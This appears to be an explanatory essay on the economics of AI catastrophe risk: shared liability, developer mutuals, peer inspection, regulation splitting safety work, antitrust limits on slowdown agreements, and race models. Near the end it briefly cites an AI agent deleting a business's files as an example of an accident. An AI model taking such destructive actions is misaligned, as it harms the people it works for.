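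Let α be how strongly safety responds to the computing power a firm spends on it, β the same for performance, and θ how much a gain in performance reduces safety. When identical firms can buy computing power more cheaply, a disaster becomes more likely if

θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a firm doubles its computing power for both purposes. If θ is 2, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster fall by about 29 per cent. If θ is 0.5, they rise by about 19 per cent.

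A subsidy for one developer can help if it is so large that rivals have little chance of winning, because the subsidised firm can then concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a developer that is somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals. The rivals may neglect safety to keep up, and the subsidised firm's extra safety spending may not offset the added risk.

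Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many combinations of values, but didn't prove them mathematically. They also don't estimate θ for real AI systems. In the model, computing becomes cheaper for every purpose, whereas a discount for safety work alone would not directly make performance cheaper. Even that discount could encourage firms to go faster, because a lower chance of disaster makes winning worth more.

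### What happens when firms share the bill

If several firms split the cost of accidents, each may take less care. Bengt Holmström analysed the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose four partners divide their earnings equally, and one could raise the total by $40 through extra work that would cost her the equivalent of $15. She would receive only $10 of the gain, so she doesn't do the work, and the other partners reason the same way. Holmström proved that, under fairly general conditions, the partners cannot solve this by changing how they divide their earnings if the shares depend only on the total and add up to all of it. They need an outsider who can take money from the whole team when it earns too little.

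Firms also overinvest when they split the bill for an accident that each could have paid for alone. Suppose each of the four firms has $10 billion, and an accident would do $10 billion of harm. A firm that pays the whole bill builds 9 units, which is the best scale for this smaller accident. If the firms split every bill equally, the share each firm pays for its own accident, s, falls from 1 to 0.25, and each builds 9.75 units.

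For a $50 billion accident, however, sharing need not weaken incentives. The firm that caused it would lose its $10 billion, a fifth of the loss, with or without sharing. Requiring the other three to pay $10 billion each raises victims' compensation from $10 billion to $40 billion and gives those firms a reason to care how the first one behaves.

| Who pays for a $50 billion accident? | Value of the research project to one firm | Value to all four | Units each firm builds if it decides alone | Units each builds if the four can enforce an agreement |
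|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the firm that caused it | $10 million | $40 million | 9 | 9 |
| All four firms | $40 million | $160 million | 9 | 6 |

With shared liability, one firm would pay for the $15 million project alone and give the results to its rivals. Any two firms would be willing to fund the $60 million project together. Sharing liability therefore leads firms to fund much more research, even if they never agree on anything else.

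But sharing does not reduce the firms' scale unless they can control one another. If each firm cut back from 9 units to 6, each would be $45 million better off on average. A firm that secretly returned to 9 would gain another $45 million but would cost each of the other three $30 million in expected payments. The firms would therefore have good reason to pay for inspections.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

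In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants with teams that include staff from other utilities. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the heads of the utilities but not with the public. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

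Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the industry's belief that an accident at any plant could threaten them all. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

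INPO evidently had more influence after the regulator acted. Plant safety improved during the 1980s, but the government was also tightening its own rules, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed.

The case is also better evidence for the effect of a shared threat than of shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a utility with one reactor would owe at most about $166 million for another company's accident, much less than it would lose if the government closed every reactor in the country.

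AI developers share some of that threat, since a catastrophe at one company could turn customers or governments against the whole industry. But most utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could describe their mistakes to each other without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers study their models. They might more readily accept inspectors from an independent body.

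### Shared residual liability

Friedman wants frontier AI developers to share liability for disasters that the responsible firm can't pay for. He models the scheme on the funds through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's customers. In the simplest version, the other developers would pay only after the responsible one had run out of money. This "exhaustion threshold" avoids the dilution of incentives that Holmström described.

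Friedman worries, though, that the threshold could destroy a firm that was close to an important safety breakthrough, or let a less careful competitor buy what was left of it. He suggests alternatives, such as having firms share any damages above a fixed sum and perhaps requiring the responsible firm to repay the others over time. Without full repayment, a lower threshold would weaken the responsible firm's incentives, because other firms would pay for losses it could have covered.

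Each developer's share of the bill would depend on the risk it posed. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses a formula to set banks' contributions. These figures measure a developer's size much better than its caution. Buying more computing power would increase what a developer owed for its rivals' accidents, which would discourage expansion a little, but doubling its safety spending would not reduce what it owed.

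The scheme would also cover little of the loss from the largest disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. One developer that could pay $400 billion would cover 2.5 per cent of a loss that size, and four such developers would cover 10 per cent. The four might have less to pay with after a disaster, since investors could lose confidence in all of them at once.

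As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme also depends on courts finding the responsible firm liable. If victims have only an even chance of winning, four developers together would expect to pay only 5 per cent of the $16 trillion. That is still twice what a single developer would pay if it were certain to lose in court, and most of the money would come from companies that now have no financial stake in one another's accidents.

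### A mutual insurer for AI developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would set and enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for joint safety research. The article argues that courts are too slow and ill-equipped for this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

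The model is the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 to insure houses against fire. Fires spread easily between the city's closely packed wooden houses, and owners didn't know their own risk or pay for all the damage they caused. According to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, the company encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

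A mutual would solve the problem of the $15 million project, because all its members would contribute. It would also collect money before an accident, whereas Friedman's scheme would collect it afterwards from firms that might by then be short of cash. But developers that expect to pay for little of a catastrophe have little reason to contribute much to a mutual, and the riskiest have the most reason to avoid its inspections. Membership would probably have to be compulsory or offer something valuable in return. Friedman's scheme could give developers a reason to join, and he expects them to form mutuals to insure themselves against their rivals' accidents.

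Unlike Franklin's company, the mutual would have few disasters to learn from, so it would have to judge members by the minor incidents they report themselves. Trout also has a professional interest in AI insurance, since he disclosed in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

Other plans use a mutual or a pool for only part of the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests combining a mutual with government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes an industry pool for regular, smaller losses, with the federal government backing insurance for the largest. The pool could learn a lot from frequent losses. But developers can pay for many of these losses themselves, so Holmström's problem would be at its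 worst unless the pool charged careless members more.

### Splitting safety work between developers and their customers

A frontier model often reaches the public through another business, such as a software company that adapts it to screen hospital patients. Either firm can make the final product safer, so each may leave the work to the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a safety rule for only the company that adapts the model can make the product less safe.

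In a simple case of their model, customers prefer safe products, so a product earns $4 million for each point of safety, and the developer and the business split this equally. The developer adds safety first. Each firm pays $x² million to add x points of safety.

| Minimum safety required by law | Points the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit ($ million) | Business's profit ($ million) |
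|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the final product | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 for the developer's model and 2.4 for the final product | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without a rule, the developer and the business each add 1 point, so the final product has 2. A rule requiring 1.8 points in the final product lowers the total to 1.8. The developer knows that the business must reach 1.8 whatever it starts with, so the developer adds nothing. The business adds all 1.8 points and keeps just enough profit to stay in the market. A requirement below 1.5 would have no effect in this case, because the developer would earn more by carrying on as before.

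Rules for both firms can leave both better off, because each wants the other to add more safety and can rely on the law to require it. In the full model, the two firms also bargain over how to split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule for the business alone backfires in a wide range of cases, provided that without the rule the developer would have done some safety work and the business would have made a profit.

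The model assumes that regulators can measure safety and that customers pay for it. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for rare catastrophes, where most of the victims may not be customers. The model also treats one firm's safety work as a substitute for the other's, but a hospital software company probably can't fix an AI model that helps people make weapons. A rule for that company alone would then reduce the danger even less, which strengthens the case for rules that apply to developers.

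### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

When the four firms agree to cut their scale from 9 units to 6, they are also restricting output, as a cartel does. Antitrust law generally forbids such agreements among competitors because they usually raise prices or leave customers with worse products.

On September 18, 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI progress. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers say the companies largely made the agreement on September 12. On that day Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported him. The subscribers say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on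 its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The lawsuit also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The subscribers treat the statement as an early sign of coordination, but it also fits the economic argument that each company would rather slow down only if its rivals did too. Supporting the same idea in public may not be enough to prove an agreement, since American courts generally want evidence that competitors committed to one another.

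*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI advances without adequate checks. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei called some forms of coordination in the second step "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

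Officials in Washington were mostly hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption, although Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators wanted to help. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

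Critics have good reason to be suspicious when firms support a slowdown, because firms can profit from restricting output even when their technology is safe. Paying for evaluators who can publish embarrassing findings is better evidence that a firm cares about safety, because it costs the firm something and doesn't raise prices.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department can, for example, tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, and at least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby group, chose the panel and didn't name the people it quoted, so their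 answers are useful for understanding the arguments but don't show how common each view is among antitrust experts.

The panel disagreed about whether existing law allows a court to weigh safety against competition. Courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's benefits to competition with its harm. One expert doubted that a court could count safety as a benefit, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected that defence. On this reading, developers could not defend a slowdown by showing that it spared outsiders more harm than it caused customers.

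Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can still do more joint safety work through existing legal routes than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The government is also revising its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which it last issued in 2000.

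The law therefore allows cooperation that improves care, such as joint research and common testing standards, more readily than cooperation that limits scale. Yet in the four-firm example, each firm still builds slightly more than 9 units with joint research, when the best number is between 5 and 6. Governments can impose limits on scale without an agreement among competitors, and the subscribers suing the AI companies don't object to government limits.

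In November, OpenAI's chief scientist also proposed that companies agree to limit the development of increasingly powerful models (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*). Even if the law allowed such an agreement, each company would have reason to break it. In the four-firm example, a firm gains $45 million by secretly going back to 9 units. Gan notes that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do.

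## Competition and races to be first

A firm with little competition restricts its output even without an agreement to do so. A monopolist has to lower its price on every unit to sell one more, so it sells less than competing firms would. If the product is hazardous, the lower output offsets part of the risk externality. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that a Pigouvian tax can therefore reduce welfare, because a monopolist that already sells too little will sell even less.

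### Monopoly and the race for a prize

Suppose buyers would pay 100 − 5q million dollars more than the production cost for the last of q units. A single seller then earns 100q − 5q² million dollars, the same profit as the firm in the worked example, and each unit still adds $50 million to the expected loss. But most buyers now pay less than the product is worth to them, and counting their gains raises the best scale from 5 units to 10.

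| Who sells the product? | Share borne (s) | Units built | Welfare ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0.2 | 9 | 247.5 |
| One firm | 1 | 5 | 187.5 |
| Many competing firms | 0.2 | 18 | 90 |
| Many competing firms | 1 | 10 | 250 |

Making sellers bear the whole loss raises welfare by $160 million if many firms compete, but lowers it by $60 million if there is only one. A monopolist builds fewer units than competing firms would, but not because of the danger. If an accident would do $500 billion of harm, a monopolist should build no units, but one with only $10 billion to lose would still build 9.

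Later work softened Buchanan's conclusion. *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* (Goel and Hsieh, 1997) showed that a tax can still help under monopoly if the monopolist doesn't restrict output very much. But *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2013) found that market power in the American cement industry counteracts the benefits of charging for carbon emissions. The industry is highly concentrated, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, although imports had taken more than a fifth of the market.

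A monopoly restrains the firm that already holds it, but firms competing to become the monopolist tend to spend too much, even on a harmless product. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million both to society and to whoever makes it first. Each research team costs $20 million and has an even chance of success. A second team raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth $25 million. A third team adds only 12.5 percentage points, worth $12.5 million, which is less than the team costs, so society should pay for only two.

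Four teams will enter, because each then has a 23.4 per cent chance of winning, worth $23.4 million, which is more than a team costs. Much of that value comes from the chance of beating a team that would have succeeded anyway. The expected gain to society falls from $35 million to less than $14 million.

Glenn Loury analysed races to be first in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). He found that each firm spends more on research than is best for society because it ignores how its effort reduces its rivals' chances. He also found that free entry can draw in too many firms. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston found in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) that too many firms can also enter ordinary markets, because a new firm pays to set up partly to win customers whom existing firms already serve. If new firms also offer customers more variety, too few may enter.

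The example also assumes that the winner captures the whole benefit. If inventors keep only 2.2 per cent of it, as Nordhaus estimated for the American economy, a $100 million prize implies a total benefit of about $4.5 billion. The best number of teams for society would then be seven instead of four. So a race for a prize does not by itself prove overinvestment, and the case against racing to build advanced AI depends mainly on the danger it poses.

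### Racing at an expected loss

Suppose two firms can each race to build a powerful AI system or hold back. The first to succeed wins a prize of 10, and if both race, each has an even chance of being first. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if one firm races and 12 per cent if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each firm 40, whether or not it raced.

A firm that races alone expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5. If both race, each expects 0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 40, or −0.4. A firm that holds back expects −4 if its rival races and 0 if its rival also holds back. Each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each expects to lose 0.4. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

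The result changes with the size of the catastrophe.

| Loss to each firm | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Payoff from holding back while the rival races | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 2 | −2 | Both race and expect to gain |
| 40 | 5 | −0.4 | −4 | Both race and expect to lose |
| 100 | −1 | −7.6 | −10 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 250 | −16 | −25.6 | −25 | Both hold back |

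When the loss is 100, a firm whose rival holds back prefers to hold back too, because racing alone would yield −1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts that the other will help.

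The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that AI developers and governments are in a stag hunt. It opposes writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". By its calculation, mutual restraint is an equilibrium at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if the catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent risk is enough. The two-firm game gives the same threshold, since racing alone stops being worthwhile when the loss reaches 90.

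The harm a firm would suffer if its rival won the race doesn't affect this threshold, because neither firm loses the race if both hold back. But it does affect how sure each firm must be that the other will hold back. When the loss is 100, a firm should hold back only if it is at least 71 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the firm would also lose 10 from a rival's victory, it must be at least 87.5 per cent sure.

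In the unpublished note *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord also doubts that companies will race to the bottom on safety, because all of them have better options. For example, they could choose at random which company drops out, or make enforceable agreements to publish their safety research. In the game with a loss of 40, tossing a coin to decide who races would give each firm an average of 0.5, which is better than mutual restraint. But the firm that lost the toss would then expect −4, and could raise that to −0.4 by racing anyway. So the agreement would need enforcement, and antitrust law might be an obstacle.

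*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma on other grounds, arguing that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The game leaves out this second effect because both firms choose at the same time. If a rival could see the firm hold back and would then do the same, the firm would be choosing between 0 for holding back and −0.4 for racing, so it would hold back even with a loss of only 40.

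None of these calculations includes people outside the two firms. If a catastrophe would cost outsiders 1,000, a coin toss acceptable to both firms would still leave outsiders with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and so an expected loss of 100. Mutual restraint protects outsiders, but the firms choose it only when their own potential losses are large enough.

### How rivals affect safety

The firms in this game can only race or hold back, but real developers also decide how much safety work to skip to go faster. Most later work on this choice builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016.

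"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

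Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than letting a rival win by e times the safety level. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those victories are now riskier by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

safety level = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls by half, two teams are completely safe, and five have a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

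Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if each knows both. A team that discovers it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by being very cautious.

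More teams usually mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With the relative importance of skill (μ) at 5 and enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

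The high risks in this model come both from the race and from what it assumes teams value. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. That might describe governments at war, but it is hard to believe of two companies if the disaster is human extinction.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

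Firms expect to gain from someone achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect to lose but race anyway. As Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. A small example with the same features shows why. The winner again gains 10, and a catastrophe again costs every firm 40. The chance that a firm's AI causes a catastrophe is proportional to the share of the firm's budget spent on speed. When budgets are small, AGI is so far off that $1 due on its arrival is worth 50 cents today. Larger budgets bring AGI closer and raise that value to 90 cents.

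| Number of firms | Risk of catastrophe, small budgets | Risk of catastrophe, large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 11.4% | 13.2% |

A firm that gambles by hurrying may end the race at once with a less safe AI, giving up whatever it could expect from continuing. In this example, when there are one or two firms, each expects to gain from continuing. Larger budgets bring the prize closer, which makes continuing more valuable, so the firms gamble less. When there are three or more, each expects to lose from continuing, and larger budgets bring that loss closer, so the firms have less to lose by gambling.

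A limit on computing power could increase the danger in an industry with very few firms and reduce it in a crowded one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm can gain by committing to slower, safer work if its rivals believe the commitment, because they slow down in response. This would explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while they invest billions in going faster, since a rule that binds every firm removes the need to keep up with rivals.

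A year earlier, one of the three had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that a race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer as more join.

Each player in this model decides how few restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but below some unknown level of restriction it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the player with the fewest restrictions, so any more cautious player can loosen its own to that level and gain strength without adding to the danger. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on the player who values winning most.

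In this model, additional players reduce the reward for recklessness, because a small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals than one. They don't add danger, because the technology either passes the catastrophic point or it doesn't. In Polborn's example, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and being 1 per cent stronger improves a player's odds against a rival by about 35 per cent. Two players accept a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe, five accept 32 per cent and ten accept 21 per cent. If being 1 per cent stronger improves the odds by only 3 per cent, two players accept less than 7 per cent.

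These are the lowest risks that rivals can sustain. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because if every other developer has dropped all restrictions, the last one gains nothing by keeping its own. A developer with no rivals would take no risk in this model, because it would win the prize anyway.

The two results differ partly because they assume different sources of danger. If all advanced AI becomes uncontrollable at about the same level of capability, Polborn's 2025 model fits better, and a tenth developer adds little danger. If each developer's system has its own flaws, every new developer is another possible source of catastrophe. The 2026 result also depends on the assumption that firms share a fixed pool of resources. A newcomer with its own money would increase both the number of firms and the size of the pool.

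### Why a larger catastrophe may not delay deployment

In the two-firm game, a large enough loss makes both firms hold back, because the second firm to race adds to the danger. If the chance of catastrophe were instead 10 per cent whether one firm raced or both did, a firm whose rival was racing would expect the same loss even if it held back. Racing would at least give it a chance at the prize, so it would race however large the loss was.

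*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, builds a theory of timing on this point. Two players are each ready to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability a. If it isn't safe, each player loses D. When the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first expects

aV − (1 − a)D − I,

and the other expects −(1 − a)D. Each wants to be first as soon as V exceeds I/a. The loss D appears in both expressions, so it drops out of the comparison.

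Suppose a is 0.9, I is 1 and D, each player's loss in a catastrophe, is 40. Each player is willing to deploy first once AGI is worth 1.1, even though it expects to lose 4 at that value and would break even only at 5.6. The two players together would break even only at 10, because a catastrophe costs them 80 in all. If D rises to 400, each player is still willing to deploy at 1.1, but their joint break-even value rises to 90. Tan calls the range of values at which a player deploys despite expecting a loss the "suicide region".

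Players have a stronger incentive to race when each believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8. If each would lose 40 in a catastrophe (D = 40), each believes that deploying first reduces its expected loss from 8 to 4. That gain exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so each would rush to deploy even if AGI earned nothing. The gain grows with D, so a player that fears a larger loss has more reason to be first. Tan suggests that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reasoned this way, and at least some of them must be wrong about being the most careful.

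The cancellation depends on a pessimistic comparison between deploying now and letting the rival deploy now, which leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety research continues. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) allow for restraint on both sides in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose between normal development and a faster programme that gives less attention to risk. Cooperation becomes more stable once the countries think the drawbacks of speed outweigh the advantage of being first, although they may still race.

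Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues study the decision to start racing, whereas Tan's players are already racing and assume that the others will accelerate. His conclusion is therefore less general than it appears. A frightening accident would not delay his players, but it could persuade players who had not yet committed to racing that holding back was worthwhile.

Tan's main remedy is to require a developer to place a deposit in escrow or in a catastrophe bond before deploying. The developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Only a developer that deploys can lose the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out when a developer compares deploying with not deploying. Tan calculates that the deposit must equal 2D, the two developers' combined loss. In the example, a deposit of 80 raises the minimum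 value at which they deploy from 1.1 to 10, the point where their joint expected gain becomes positive.

A deposit of 80 is larger than necessary. In Tan's formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in ten. If the developer always forfeits the deposit by deploying without a certificate, as Tan describes, it needs to equal only the expected loss, 2(1 − a)D, which is 8. The deposit then works like a Pigouvian tax on uncertified deployment, which the developer pays before a catastrophe could leave no one to collect it.

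But the calculation includes only the two players' losses. If a catastrophe would cost everyone else 4,000, the forfeited sum would have to be 408, which would rule out uncertified deployment for any prize near 10. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but points out that a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat. He also warns that a developer might willingly forfeit its deposit if losing the race meant losing everything. The scheme also relies on certifiers who can tell whether a system is safe.

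Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to be first. In Tan's example, the second player would need to receive about 44 per cent of the AGI's value for both to wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. Developers could promise this in advance through a windfall clause, a commitment to share extraordinary profits. The promise would need strong enforcement because the winner would have to give up nearly half of an enormous prize.

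Firms can also release too early when the harm falls only on outsiders. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper by Qi (2026), AI models become better and safer the longer a firm works on them, but the first to release takes most of the market. Suppose each year of work removes 63 per cent of a model's remaining faults, firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, and the first to release gets 70 per cent of the market. A firm without rivals would wait about 2.4 years and release a model at 91 per cent of the best possible quality. With a rival, the first firm would release after less than five months, at about 32 per cent. In Qi's example the harm grows with the square of the shortfall in quality, so it would be about 56 times greater than without a rival.

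In Qi's model, a tax equal to the harm makes firms take into account the harm they cause outsiders, but they still rush to beat each other. A minimum quality standard can correct both problems. A compulsory waiting period backfires if firms must stop improving a model once the wait begins, because they then submit it sooner and release a worse one.

### Evidence on which model fits

AI developers show many signs of feeling pressure to race. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development or delay releases when safety measures lagged. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. Two months earlier, OpenAI had declared a "Code Red" after a Google model overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved staff and money from other products to speed up its response.

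In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports both this statement and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which the company presented as a large step towards AGI.

These events show that developers respond to one another, but not whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Firms race in a prisoner's dilemma, and they also race in a stag hunt if they don't trust each other. In both cases, they would welcome a rule that bound everyone. Their behavior differs only when a firm can break an agreement unnoticed. It would cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it would keep the agreement as long as it expected its rival to do the same. Records of what developers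 did during an unmonitored pause would be good evidence, but no such pause has happened.

Mutual restraint also requires a developer's own loss to be large enough compared with the prize. At a 10 per cent risk, the loss must be at least nine times the prize. Anthropic's shareholders had about $1.65 trillion to lose in early December 2026, so in purely financial terms the prize would have to be worth less than about $183 billion to them. Abraham and colleagues cite much larger estimates of AI's worldwide benefits, as high as $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year, although no single company would keep all of that. The case for a stag hunt among companies therefore depends mostly on executives fearing for their own lives or caring about other people's.

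The Manhattan Project is one historical case in which people had to weigh the fear of catastrophe against a race to be first. In 1942 some of its physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Compton later said he would stop the work if the probability was above about three in a million. Calculations put the probability slightly lower, and the work continued.

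So the size of the catastrophe did affect at least one leader in the middle of a race, contrary to Tan's model. But racers may set themselves a strict limit and then convince themselves that they have met it. Polborn calls the precision of Compton's limit "pure fantasy", since the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. A later hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times as much energy as its designers had calculated. A more realistic estimate of the risk of igniting the atmosphere might have been 1 per cent, thousands of times above Compton's limit.

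The incentive to race also depends on how long the winner stays ahead. Tan's strongest results assume that second place is worth nothing. A RAND report on the economics of AGI sets out two views. Rivals may invest and imitate until the lead disappears, as with earlier technologies, or AGI may be different enough that the leader could stay ahead permanently. The current market fits the first view better, since Zhang and colleagues found that newer models quickly take revenue from leading ones. That could change if AI systems began to improve themselves much faster than competitors could copy them. Developers' beliefs matter as much as the facts, because a firm that expects a permanent lead will race for one even if it is wrong.

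Competition can encourage some kinds of safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is often hard to separate from quality, so fierce competition should lead developers to spend heavily on preventing many kinds of accident. For example, a business won't keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its files. The paper argues that developers instead neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A better test of the race models would therefore compare spending on problems that customers notice with spending on problems they don't, before and after a strong rival appears. Total safety spending would be a poor test because it combines the two.

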